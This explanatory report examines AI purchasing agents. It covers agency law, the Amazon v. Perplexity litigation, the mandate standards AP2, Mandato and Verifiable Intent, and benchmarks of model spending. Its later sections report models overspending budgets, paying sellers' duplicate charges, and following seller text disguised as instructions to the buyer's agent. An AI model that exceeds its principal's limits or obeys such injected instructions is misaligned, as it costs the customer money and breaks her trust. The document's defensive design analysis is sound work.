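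In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) prefer to treat agency law as a specification of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than apply it to programs directly. Much online commerce already runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program make only certain requests of another, so a seller's system can refuse what a human agent might be talked into. Desai and Riedl also want developers to build loyalty into alignment training, because they find it missing from current practice. In the earlier paper they ask for disclosure, so that a seller can learn who the principal is. They worry that describing software as if it were a human representative helps people who want to argue that it is conscious.

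Desai and Riedl respond to scholars who take the comparison further. Jonathan Zittrain, who fears runaway purchases such as an order for a thousand pizzas, has urged society to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense". Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They would judge the systems' actions by objective standards and hold the people and companies that deploy them responsible. Noam Kolt uses agency theory to diagnose the problems with AI agents but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go furthest, arguing, according to Desai and Riedl, that software will soon reach general intelligence and should then be treated as humans are. If that treatment included the capacity to own property and be sued, comment e's reason for excluding programs would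 no longer apply.

Desai and Riedl are right that having software enforce a limit is better than suing after the software exceeds it. But some programs will still overspend, and Desai and Riedl's approach does not tell a judge how to divide the loss between a customer and a shop. Agency law has a rule for this, which judges have applied in cases about horses, hogs and cotton.

### The same purchases under each view

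If an AI purchasing agent is only a tool, every order it places may count as the customer's own. The $100 limit then amounts to a private intention, which is no defence because contract law generally holds people to what they appear to have agreed to. There is a narrow exception if the shop knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake. These rules apply whether she gave the program one errand or all the household's shopping.

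If courts borrow agency rules, the difference between special and general authority matters again. A program told to buy one pair of shoes has special authority, and a shop with no sign from the customer of wider authority would bear the risk that the program overspends. A program that has ordered from the same grocer for a year resembles a general agent, and the grocer could rely on that pattern of orders.

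| What the program does | If it is a tool | If agency rules apply by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders $140 shoes in her name, against a $100 limit, from a shop that knows of her only through the program | She probably pays | She pays only if she ratifies |
| Buys the same pair through her own account at a shop | She probably pays | She probably pays, because she gave the program her login |
| Adds forbidden bottled water to a regular grocery order | She pays | She pays, through apparent authority |
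| Orders 140 pairs of shoes | She has a good defence if the shop should have noticed the mistake | She has a good defence, because the order should have prompted questions |
| Pays $140 at a shop that has seen the $100 limit | She has a good defence, because the shop knew | She does not pay unless she ratifies |

The two views give clearly different answers only in the first row, partly because contract law already gives some weight to what the seller should have noticed. Another reason is that a customer who gives a program the password to her shop account has given it something the shop treats as proof of identity, and a court could reasonably hold her responsible for that under either view.

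The first row will matter more if programs start dealing openly with sellers that have no earlier connection with the customer. Agency rules seem fairer than the tool rule in those dealings if the seller can easily check the limit. If it can't, it would be hard to justify making every shop bear the cost of a stranger's faulty software, since the customer chose that software.

### Whether a seller must admit the program

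A customer's permission does not oblige a seller to deal with her agent. A shopkeeper can normally turn away a human assistant and ask the customer to come in person. Authority determines whether the customer must pay if the shopkeeper does deal with the assistant. American courts have recently considered a different kind of permission, under laws against computer hacking.

The dispute concerns the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent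 ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the federal claim requires Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Amazon initially won when Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity, on 9 March 2026, from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*. In that earlier case, a company had entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent, and the appeals court held that it also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stop. On this reasoning, a customer can authorise a program to act for her but cannot authorise its maker to enter Amazon's computers.

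The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, Perplexity had probably not accessed it. The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

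This is the same idea as in comment e to § 1.04, but the ruling does not decide who owes money for a mistaken purchase. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left other claims open, including tort claims. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for shoppers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them, and people could break a website's rules without having read them.

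Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, having blocked Meta's assistant Muse the evening before. Both actions rely on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

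In its notice to Muse users, Amazon pointed out that customers had agreed to its Conditions of Use. But as Search Engine Journal observes, that agreement binds the shopper, not Meta, even though all of Amazon's complaints were about Meta. An Amazon spokesperson argued that agents should respect a seller's decision about whether to take part. The spokesperson compared agents with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app lists restaurants in its own marketplace, while Muse uses the customer's existing account.

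Amazon's case against Perplexity continues. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering", might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had trimmed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August decision relied on evidence that the assistant worked through a browser on the user's own computer and that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The claims about phones and tablets may show how far the decision extends to other arrangements.

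### A presumption of authorisation

Wu objects to making the answer depend on where the software runs, because many newer agents run on their provider's computers. Wu would instead have courts presume that when an agent is following the user's directions, its provider has the same right of access as the user. A platform could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular session for its own purposes.

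Part of the argument comes from agency law, under which delegated authority covers the task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Another part comes from *Van Buren*, a Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money. The sergeant was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the hacking statute. Wu argues that Amazon's objection is similar, because the customer's password still works and Amazon objects only to the software she uses with it. And because the statute is criminal, people should be able to tell in advance whether they are breaking it.

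The presumption seems sensible for ordinary errands. It is harder to apply to Riedl and Desai's example of the $450 item, where the program carries out the user's errand but picks the seller that benefits its provider. Amazon would also have trouble proving the provider's purpose, because it never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain other evidence through litigation. That is true, but litigation is slow and expensive.

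Even if courts accepted the presumption, which would protect providers from liability for hacking, sellers could still refuse agents. Wu would let sellers close the accounts of customers who break their terms, sue for breach of contract and block automated traffic.

### Delegation rights

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes something closer to a right of entry. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke this authority, and the proxy must act as her representative, without becoming a new account holder or doing anything she could not do herself.

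The proposal rests on an economic model of the user, the agent's provider and the platform. If the platform can exclude agents whenever it likes, users and providers will invest too little in them, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, providers may spend too little on safety, since some of the harm falls on other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could exclude an agent that failed the certification standard.

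To qualify, an agent would need explicit authorisation from the user, who could withdraw it, and would have to keep records that others can audit. It would also have to respect limits on how often it contacts the site, collect no more data than necessary and reduce security risks. Zhang and Xu exclude agents that scrape sites, evade payment security or get around tests designed to keep out bots.

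Zhang and Xu support the proposal with simulations, which they describe as illustrative and not as estimates of any real dispute. In these simulations, certification can do better than either extreme under the assumptions they chose. They also accept that platform control may be preferable where the risks to privacy or infrastructure are high. The proposal would require a change in the law wherever a seller's terms now forbid outside agents, and it would need a certifier that favours neither the large platforms nor the agents' makers.

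A delegation right would also do little to keep an agent within the limits its user sets. Zhang and Xu's restriction on scope mainly concerns what the account holder may do on the platform. If a customer can spend $140 on shoes through her account, a certified agent that spent $140 on them would not exceed her account privileges, even if she had told it to spend no more than $100.

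## Writing a limited purchasing mandate

A customer who wants an AI purchasing agent to stay within limits must state those limits in a form software can check. "At most $100" is nearly in that form. Most shopping instructions are much vaguer, because people expect whoever does the shopping to know the rest.

### What an ordinary instruction leaves open

A purchasing mandate has to specify the item, the seller, the price and what it includes, the quantity, the number of purchases, the dates and the payment method. It should also cover substitutes, the seller's terms, and when the agent has to ask the principal. Few people mention more than two or three of these.

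In an article on AI purchasing, the law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. "Usual" might mean the last cartridge the office bought, the one it buys most often, the user's preferred brand, or whatever the employer's approved vendor sells, and the other details of the order are just as uncertain.

| Matter | What "reorder the usual toner" leaves open |
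|---|---|
| Item | Which past purchase counts as the usual one? |
| Seller | May the agent use a new shop if the familiar one has run out? |
| Price | Is there a ceiling, and does it include tax and delivery? |
| Quantity | One cartridge, or a full set of colours? |
| Number of purchases | Once, or every time the printer runs low? |
| Dates | Today, or when the price drops? |
| Payment method | The company card, or the office's account with the vendor? |
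| Substitutes | Would another maker's compatible cartridge do? |
| Seller's terms | May the agent accept a subscription, or a sale without returns? |
| When to ask | How large a change in price or product needs approval? |

An assistant who has worked in the office for a year could answer most of these questions without thinking, but a program has to infer the answers from past orders or use its developers' defaults.

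FBT Gibbons extends the example to a dispute. The agent buys a substitute cartridge from a new seller, pays extra for overnight delivery so that the office won't run out, and charges the company card. The office manager objects to the charge, but the platform's records show that the purchase met its substitution rule and stayed below its spending threshold.

### Recorded permission and legal authority

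Those records show what the system would let the program do, but they don't establish that the manager's instruction covered a new seller, a different cartridge and an overnight premium. If a court extends agency rules to programs, it has to apply the usual test for actual authority to what the manager conveyed.

A recorded permission can be wider or narrower than the authority the manager gave. If the platform turned on substitution by default and she never saw the setting, the setting is poor evidence of what she wanted. If she types "get it here by tomorrow, whatever it costs" but the system still applies last year's $80 cap, a $95 order is within the agent's authority, although the software will block it.

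Whether the agent may pay the overnight premium depends on implied authority, which the article at one point mislabels "apparent authority". Paying a modest premium is probably incidental to the task if the office could not otherwise print. Buying from a new seller is harder to justify, especially if the employer keeps a list of approved vendors.

FBT Gibbons expects more disputes as programs gain discretion. If the user picks the product, seller and price, and the software only completes the checkout, there is little to dispute. A limit of "$500 on office supplies" leaves much more room for disagreement, for example over whether the software may switch brands or buy bundled subscriptions.

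Apparent authority is difficult to apply here because the seller usually sees only an order from a platform it recognises, and never learns what the user asked for. A signed mandate helps when the program shows it to the seller, because it is the principal's own statement, like the written authorities in the older cases. But the mandate is still only evidence of the agent's authority, and the user may have told the program things that the mandate does not record.

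### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for mandates of this kind. Google created it and announced it in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are now developing it further. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the program buys, and the program shows this mandate to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers how the program pays and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

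Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate lists constraints that a later purchase must satisfy, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates herself. If she wants the program to buy in her absence, she signs open mandates in advance. The program later signs closed ones and presents them with hers, so each verifier can compare the purchase with her limits.

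A closed mandate that the customer signs matches the narrowest kind of special authority, because it leaves the agent nothing to decide. An open mandate can express special authority, such as permission to buy one pair of shoes when the price falls, or something close to general authority.

The program drafts the mandate, and the specification does not prescribe how. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the program to restate the customer's request to her as it has interpreted it. She then confirms on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model. This is a good safeguard for one pair of shoes, because she would easily notice if the program had written "black" when she said "brown". It is weaker for a list of sixty groceries, which many people would approve without reading.

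Versions from 2025 recorded the customer's conditions in an Intent Mandate and a finished basket in a Cart Mandate. Third-party code on docs.rs, a software documentation site, still gives the Intent Mandate a yes-or-no field that sets whether the program needs further approval before buying.

### The defined constraints

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints, on sellers and items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the other eight.

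| Constraint | Mandate | A purchase passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The seller is on the list |
| Line items | Checkout | The basket matches the listed items and quantities exactly |
| Amount range | Payment | The final amount is no more than the maximum, no less than any minimum, and in the stated currency |
| Budget | Payment | This payment plus all earlier payments under the mandate does not exceed the total |
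| Agent recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last purchase, and the number of purchases is within any maximum |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The business receiving the money is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Payment | The company that starts the payment on the customer's behalf is on the list |
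| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls within the stated period |
| Reference | Payment | The payment belongs to a particular open Checkout Mandate |

Sellers and payees are on separate lists because different companies check each list. The payment companies don't need to know what is in the basket, so the program shows them only the constraints on payment.

Some matters in the toner example have no constraint of their own. No constraint covers the seller's terms, although a sample checkout in the documentation includes "30-day returns" and standard shipping. Substitutes are allowed only if the customer has listed them as acceptable items. No constraint requires the program to ask the customer first, but a seller that is unsure what she wants can make her confirm the purchase. She can get a similar effect by setting a low maximum, because the program then needs her direct approval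 for anything more expensive.

Developers can add constraints by giving each one a unique name, a set of fields and a test. But under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. This rule is safer, since a seller that ignored an unfamiliar "no alcohol" constraint could let the agent buy alcohol. However, a customer with an unusual limit may find that no seller's software will accept her mandate. The resulting error can prompt her to approve the purchase herself.

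### The two instructions as mandates

The shoe and household instructions might look like this, with the household mandate covering December.

| | One pair of shoes | Household supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers and payees | The shoe shop | The grocer and the pharmacy |
| Line items | One brown pair in her size, by product code | None |
| Amount range | At most 10000 cents | At most 20000 cents per order |
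| Budget | None | $400 |
| Recurrence | None | On demand |
| Payment instrument | Her debit card | Her debit card |
| Execution date | Until 24 December | 1 to 31 December |
| Reference | The Checkout Mandate for the shoes | A Checkout Mandate that lists only the two sellers |

Suppose the program finds the shoes for $92 with $9.50 for shipping. The final amount is 10150 cents, so the purchase fails. The same pair with $6 shipping would pass.

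The constraint may be stricter than the spoken instruction, because the amount range applies to the whole payment, not just the shelf price. If the customer means the shelf price, the defined constraints give her no way to cap it separately. She could raise the maximum to 11000 cents, but that would also allow a $110 pair with free delivery.

Small differences in wording also matter. One scenario in the documentation is an instruction to buy shoes "when the price drops below $100". Taken literally, that requires a maximum of 9999 cents.

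The units also need care. The amount range takes a whole number of cents, but the specification's sample gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that read this figure as cents would reject almost every purchase. The specification gives no unit for the budget constraint, and the sample figure of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If a developer writes 40000 for a $400 budget and the verifier reads that as dollars, the customer has authorised $40,000. Both mistakes are easy to fix in a draft standard, but the second could be expensive until it is fixed.

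Another choice is how long the mandate should last. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the program can finish the task, and its sample open mandates expire after an hour. An hour is enough to buy shoes already on sale, but a program waiting for a price to fall may need weeks.

### Matching a basket to a list

The line-items constraint has the most complicated test. Each entry in the list gives a quantity and the products that would satisfy it. In AP2's example, the customer wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of a particular brand of socks. A basket with the socks and either pair of shoes passes. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with only shoes or only socks.

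The specification suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network. Let D be the total quantity the mandate requires, B the number of items in the basket, and F the largest number of basket items the software can match to entries without using any item or place twice. The basket passes only if F = D = B.

For a basket of red shoes and socks, D, B and F are all 2. For a basket with one red pair of shoes and one blue pair, D and B are both 2, but F is only 1 because only one pair can fill the shoe place and nothing fills the sock place. If the seller adds shoe polish to a correct basket, B rises to 3 while D and F stay at 2, so the basket fails. The rule therefore catches the bundled extras that FBT Gibbons worries about.

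A simple checklist could give the wrong answer when entries overlap. Suppose one entry accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the basket contains one pair of each. If the software assigns the red pair to the first entry, the remaining blue pair doesn't fit the second, and the software wrongly rejects the basket. The flow calculation avoids this error by assigning the blue pair to the first entry and the red pair to the second.

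An ambiguity remains when an entry asks for more than one item. If it asks for two pairs and accepts red or blue, the flow calculation allows one of each. But the description of the field listing acceptable products requires "one and only one" of them to be present, which suggests that both pairs must be the same colour.

The rule does not allow partial purchases. If the shop has no socks, the program cannot buy the shoes alone, just as the order for 500 mining shares in *Olyphant v. McNair* did not authorise the purchase of 100. The program also cannot buy the socks from a second shop under the same mandate, because the test does not allow a list to be split across several checkouts. The treatise writer Livermore would have been more lenient with an agent who had to fill an order from several sellers. To prevent duplicate purchases, the specification leaves split orders to future extensions.

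### A budget that does not reset

In December the household program places orders of $180, $150 and $90. The first two bring the running total to $330. The third would bring it to $420, which is over the $400 limit, so it fails even though each order is below the $200 maximum. The failed order doesn't count toward the total, so the program can still spend up to $70.

The total carries over from one month to the next. Without the December end date, the program would have only the same $70 to spend from January on. A limit of "$400 a month" therefore needs a new mandate each month. A single $4,800 mandate for the year would have the right total but would let the program spend all of it in January.

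The recurrence constraint does not solve this. Its "monthly" setting requires purchases to be a month apart, so it would block the second December order. Several orders in a month need the "on demand" setting or a shorter interval such as weekly. A family that does one big shop a month could combine the monthly setting with a maximum of 40000 cents per order, and one mandate could then cover the year.

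Replacing a mandate partway through the month can also let the program overspend. Suppose the customer signs a new $400 mandate on 15 December to add a third shop. The new mandate's running total starts at zero, so the program could spend $400 on top of what it has already spent. The payments company Dakota warns of this in the documentation for its own mandates, which do have monthly limits. Dakota lets the customer amend a mandate without erasing past spending, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit has 11,000 left if the customer raises the limit to 20,000. Where a budget constraint applies only to a single mandate, the customer has to cancel the old mandate and put only the unspent amount in the new one.

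It is also unclear whether a program can reuse an open mandate. The specification forbids the program from presenting another open mandate unless the verifier has rejected the previous one, to stop it from approving several baskets under one mandate. Read literally, this rule would block the second household order, which the recurrence constraint plainly allows. The drafters were presumably thinking of single purchases.

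### Why the constraints suit special authority better

The constraints express special authority well because an exact list of items, a maximum and a short expiry have much the same effect as the old rule of strict pursuit. A similar pair of shoes for $80 would fail the line-items test even though it was cheaper.

General authority is harder to write down. The household mandate limits the money, the sellers and the dates, but it does not restrict purchases to household supplies. If the pharmacy sells gift cards, an order for $190 of them meets every limit. A human agent would know that the customer did not have gift cards in mind.

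A list of approved groceries would not help much, because the line-items rule requires exact quantities. The customer could authorise any ten items from a list of 200, subject to the ambiguity about mixed products, but she could not authorise whichever ones run out. She also could not write "no bottled water", because the rule can only list acceptable products. She would need a new constraint that the grocer's software also recognised.

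AP2's documentation defends this approach by pointing out that the constraints firmly limit the possible loss, even if somebody has manipulated the program into choosing badly. This benefits the customer, who knows that at most $400 is at stake. But general authority has traditionally depended on what a job usually involves, and a spending limit is a rather crude substitute for that.

The toner instruction falls between the two. It covers many purchases of one product, so it is general under the continuity test, though it would be easy to list the cartridge and cap the price. But only the Payment Mandate has a recurrence constraint, so it is unclear whether the list in an open Checkout Mandate can be used to buy a second cartridge or the office manager has to sign a new mandate each time.

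### Mandato's grants

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a more general design, for any action an AI agent takes through software tools. It borrows from the contract of mandate in the Italian Civil Code, a relative of the French mandate. Racioppi defines a mandate as

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

Here id is a unique identifier, P is the principal and A is the agent. Σ is a list of grants, Γ contains surrounding conditions such as the time of day, and V is the period of validity. D determines whether the agent may delegate to other agents, whose powers can never be wider than the agent's own. The last element, σ, is the principal's digital signature.

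Each grant has four parts, written g = (τ, Π, κ, q). The first, τ, names a tool, such as the one that places an order. The second, Π, constrains the details of the order, and the third, κ, determines whether a conforming order goes ahead automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. The last, q, is an optional quota, such as a total amount for the period of validity. The software refuses any action that no grant covers.

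The third part gives the customer a direct way to write "ask me first", which the AP2 constraints lack. She could let the program place orders of up to $60 automatically and require confirmation for orders between $60.01 and $200. She would have to keep these ranges separate because, under Racioppi's decision rule as written, an order that satisfies an automatic grant goes through even if another grant requires confirmation or forbids it. Each quota applies to only one grant, so a $400 quota on each would allow $800 in total. To limit the total to $400, she would have to divide that amount between the two grants.

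The constraint language can test only whether a field is present and whether a value equals another, appears on a list, falls within a numerical range or begins with certain characters. Racioppi excludes anything more powerful because a mandate that could run arbitrary calculations would become a program that nobody could easily audit. Each test should be explainable in one line. The restriction is sensible for a document that lawyers and customers have to read, though it rules out many things they may want to write.

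Nobody knows yet how many of users' needs fit the language, though a planned test will measure the share among pilot users. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no experimental results. Racioppi also accepts that the law has not settled whether these mandates count as legal acts of delegation.

Mandato's version of ratification differs somewhat from the legal one. A principal can later approve an action that the software denied or referred for confirmation, and the system adds that approval to the record. But if the software blocked a purchase, there is no completed act to ratify, so the later approval is better described as new authority to make the purchase.

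### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard has published a draft standard closer to AP2. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), the company's chief digital officer, announced it in March 2026 and described it as co-developed with Google and aligned with AP2. It makes the same distinction between purchases the customer approves directly and purchases the program makes within her limits. A mandate for the second kind lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, so a single mandate could not cover all 31 days of December.

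Mastercard's draft *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is unusually explicit about which limits software can enforce. Its example is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Verifiers can test the amount, payee and merchant, but product name, brand, colour and size provide only "informational context". Yet Fourez expects people to delegate tasks such as buying an item in the right size. A product code specific to that size could make the size enforceable, but a note saying "size 9" would not stop the program from buying a size 7.

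The existing constraints do not address conditions outside the transaction, but an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would extend this vocabulary to cover them. For the toner, a useful condition might be that the printer is running low.

### A sensible substitute

None of these languages can express "a sensible substitute". The office manager can list substitutes she foresees, such as the high-capacity version of the same cartridge. But when the maker replaces both cartridges with a new model under a new code, the list won't include it.

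She could instead try to define a good substitute as a cartridge that fits the printer, prints at least as many pages and costs no more than 10 per cent extra. A program could check each condition if sellers supplied reliable data and their software recognised the constraints. But the rule would allow a cartridge that invalidates the printer's warranty and exclude one that costs 11 per cent more, even on the night before a deadline. Racioppi makes the general point that constraints limit "authority, not judgment", so a permitted action can still be a bad idea.

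AP2 and Mandato both deliberately prevent language models from checking purchases, although a model could probably judge substitutes better than a fixed rule. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for every check, and Mandato allows no model output in the decision. They exclude models because hidden instructions on a product page could persuade one to approve the wrong substitute, and AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks.

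For now it seems best to let the program suggest a substitute and have the customer approve it as a closed mandate. The toner instruction would then cover the listed cartridge from the approved vendor for up to $80 including delivery, and the program would have to ask about anything else. This works only if someone is available to answer, so an office that runs out of toner on a Saturday may have to wait until Monday.

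## Keeping an AI purchasing agent within its limits

To enforce a spending limit, a customer can tell the AI purchasing agent the limit and rely on it to obey, or have separate software block any payment above the limit. The best models now keep to a clearly stated price ceiling almost every time. Agents do worse when a seller tries to cheat them, or when the limit depends on earlier spending or changes partway through the job.

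### Obeying a stated ceiling

In 2025, some models still overspent fairly often. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models bargaining over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 products at five budget levels. The buyer was told to accept a deal only if it was within budget. GPT-4o-mini broke this rule 0.36% of the time, OpenAI's o3 2.73%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 11.76%. No buyer overspent when its budget was at least the retail price. The lowest budget was 20% below the seller's wholesale cost, so the buyer should have walked away, but some models kept bargaining until they agreed to a price above their budget.

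Choosing from a list is easier than bargaining. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a mock shop page with eight products and told them to stay within a budget. They ran 50 trials for each product category tested, shuffling the products each time. The newest models they tried, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found similar results with 16 models shopping for clothes. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the shopper's stated ceiling, the models bought it only 0.4% of the time. Even the models that bought everything below the ceiling stopped buying above it.

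Staying within a budget is harder for a whole basket because the agent has to add up prices and apply discounts. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on shopping with coupons, and 85% of results kept to a stated cap. When the request was to spend "around" a certain sum, only 49% landed in the intended range, often because the agent treated the figure as a maximum and spent too little. A customer who cares most about not overspending would prefer this error to exceeding the figure.

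The most recent test also involved real payments. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 current models 80 tasks in which they bought financial data from simulated sellers, with budgets of a few cents. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 tasks, and none made a payment or budget error. Each model tried each task only once, and the researchers accessed the models through a service that their own company runs. Still, for the leading models, these results supersede Zhu and colleagues' findings of overspending.

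Other current models are less dependable. Of the 960 runs, 119 contained at least one payment or budget error. A customer usually doesn't choose which model her shopping service uses, and the service has a reason to prefer a cheap one. In the same benchmark's research tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $2.20 per question and GPT-6 Luna about 1.5 cents.

### Bad purchases within the limit

An agent can stay within its budget and still waste money. In one of the tasks set by Chen and colleagues, two Claude models had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked them to pay again for a document they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document from another seller for one cent, spending 2.2 cents in all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the second charge and spent only 1.3 cents. Both totals were below the budget of 2.4 cents, so a spending limit would have allowed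 the duplicate payment, and comparing the totals would have favored Sonnet even though it was cheated.

Opus refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Sonnet agreed to all nine, although it passed every task in the group that mainly tested budgeting. Across all 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 of these requests and accepted a price above the seller's list price in 60 of 343 encounters. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, and GPT-6 Luna passed two of them.

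Sellers can also influence which product the agent picks. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

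Some of the models' odd habits also benefited honest sellers. The models in that market chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so replying quickly helped a business more than offering a better price. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, models favoured products in the top row, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of sales in a quarter of the experiments.

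All of these models are at least a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score against dishonest sellers suggests that the best models are now much harder to fool. Crude tricks are probably a shrinking problem for anyone using a leading model. It is less clear that the preference for first offers has gone, because a model that resists every fraud can still fail to compare prices.

A high spending limit can raise the price a buyer pays. Buyers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues bargained less hard when they had more to spend. When their budget was 20% above the retail price, some paid more than retail, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it. Hamilton had the same worry about his hogs when he told his broker to keep the letter private. A customer who expects to pay $90 for shoes may therefore do better with a limit of $95 than with $150, even if she would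 be willing to pay $150.

### Enforcement outside the model

Software that checks each purchase can enforce a limit even if the model ignores it. The AP2 specification describes the agent itself as a "potential attacker", which is why ordinary code carries out every check. For one brown pair of shoes at no more than $100, the process works like this:

1. The shopping program drafts two open mandates, one describing the shoes and one limiting the payment. It sends them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. The customer reads the limits there and signs.
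2. Both open mandates contain the public half of a cryptographic key belonging to the program. Whoever uses the mandates must sign with the private half, so a thief who copies them cannot spend her money.
3. The program finds the shoes for $92, and the shop sends it a signed checkout document listing the item and the price. The program signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document.
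4. The credential provider, which is the company that supplies her card details, compares the payment with her signed limits. It releases a payment credential only if every constraint is met. The card network may run the same check.
5. The shop confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and that the shoes match her open mandate. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout.
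6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt, whether they accept the purchase or reject it.

If the program picks a $140 pair instead, the credential provider refuses at the fourth step and the shop does not receive a usable payment. In the older cases, a careful seller had to ask the principal about a special agent's authority. Here the seller gets an answer automatically. The price limit goes to the payment companies, so the shop does not have to learn how much the customer would have paid.

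Some purchases have to go back to her for approval, for example when the verifier does not recognise a constraint or the seller finds the request too vague. AP2 also lets her bank or any other company in the chain require an extra security check, which she completes on the trusted surface.

If she later disputes the purchase, anyone who has both mandates and both receipts can recalculate the hashes and confirm that all four documents concern the same shoes at the same price. The documents are good evidence of what she signed and what each company saw, but they cannot show that she understood what she signed.

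The checks are less independent than they look, because AP2 lets one company play several or all of these roles. If the company that runs the shopping program also supplies the approval screen and the card details, a fault or conflict of interest in that company could affect the drafting, the approval and the payment check at once. Some verifiers may also accept a signature because the agent's provider is on a list of trusted companies, even if the customer hasn't signed. A customer would probably be better protected if she kept her card with a company that doesn't run the agent.

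### How much an enforced limit guarantees

AP2's claim that enforced constraints cap the possible loss, even if the agent is manipulated, is largely true of the payment itself. If the companies do their checks properly, a manipulated agent with a $100 mandate for one pair of shoes can waste at most $100, and requiring a particular pair from a particular shop leaves little room to waste even that.

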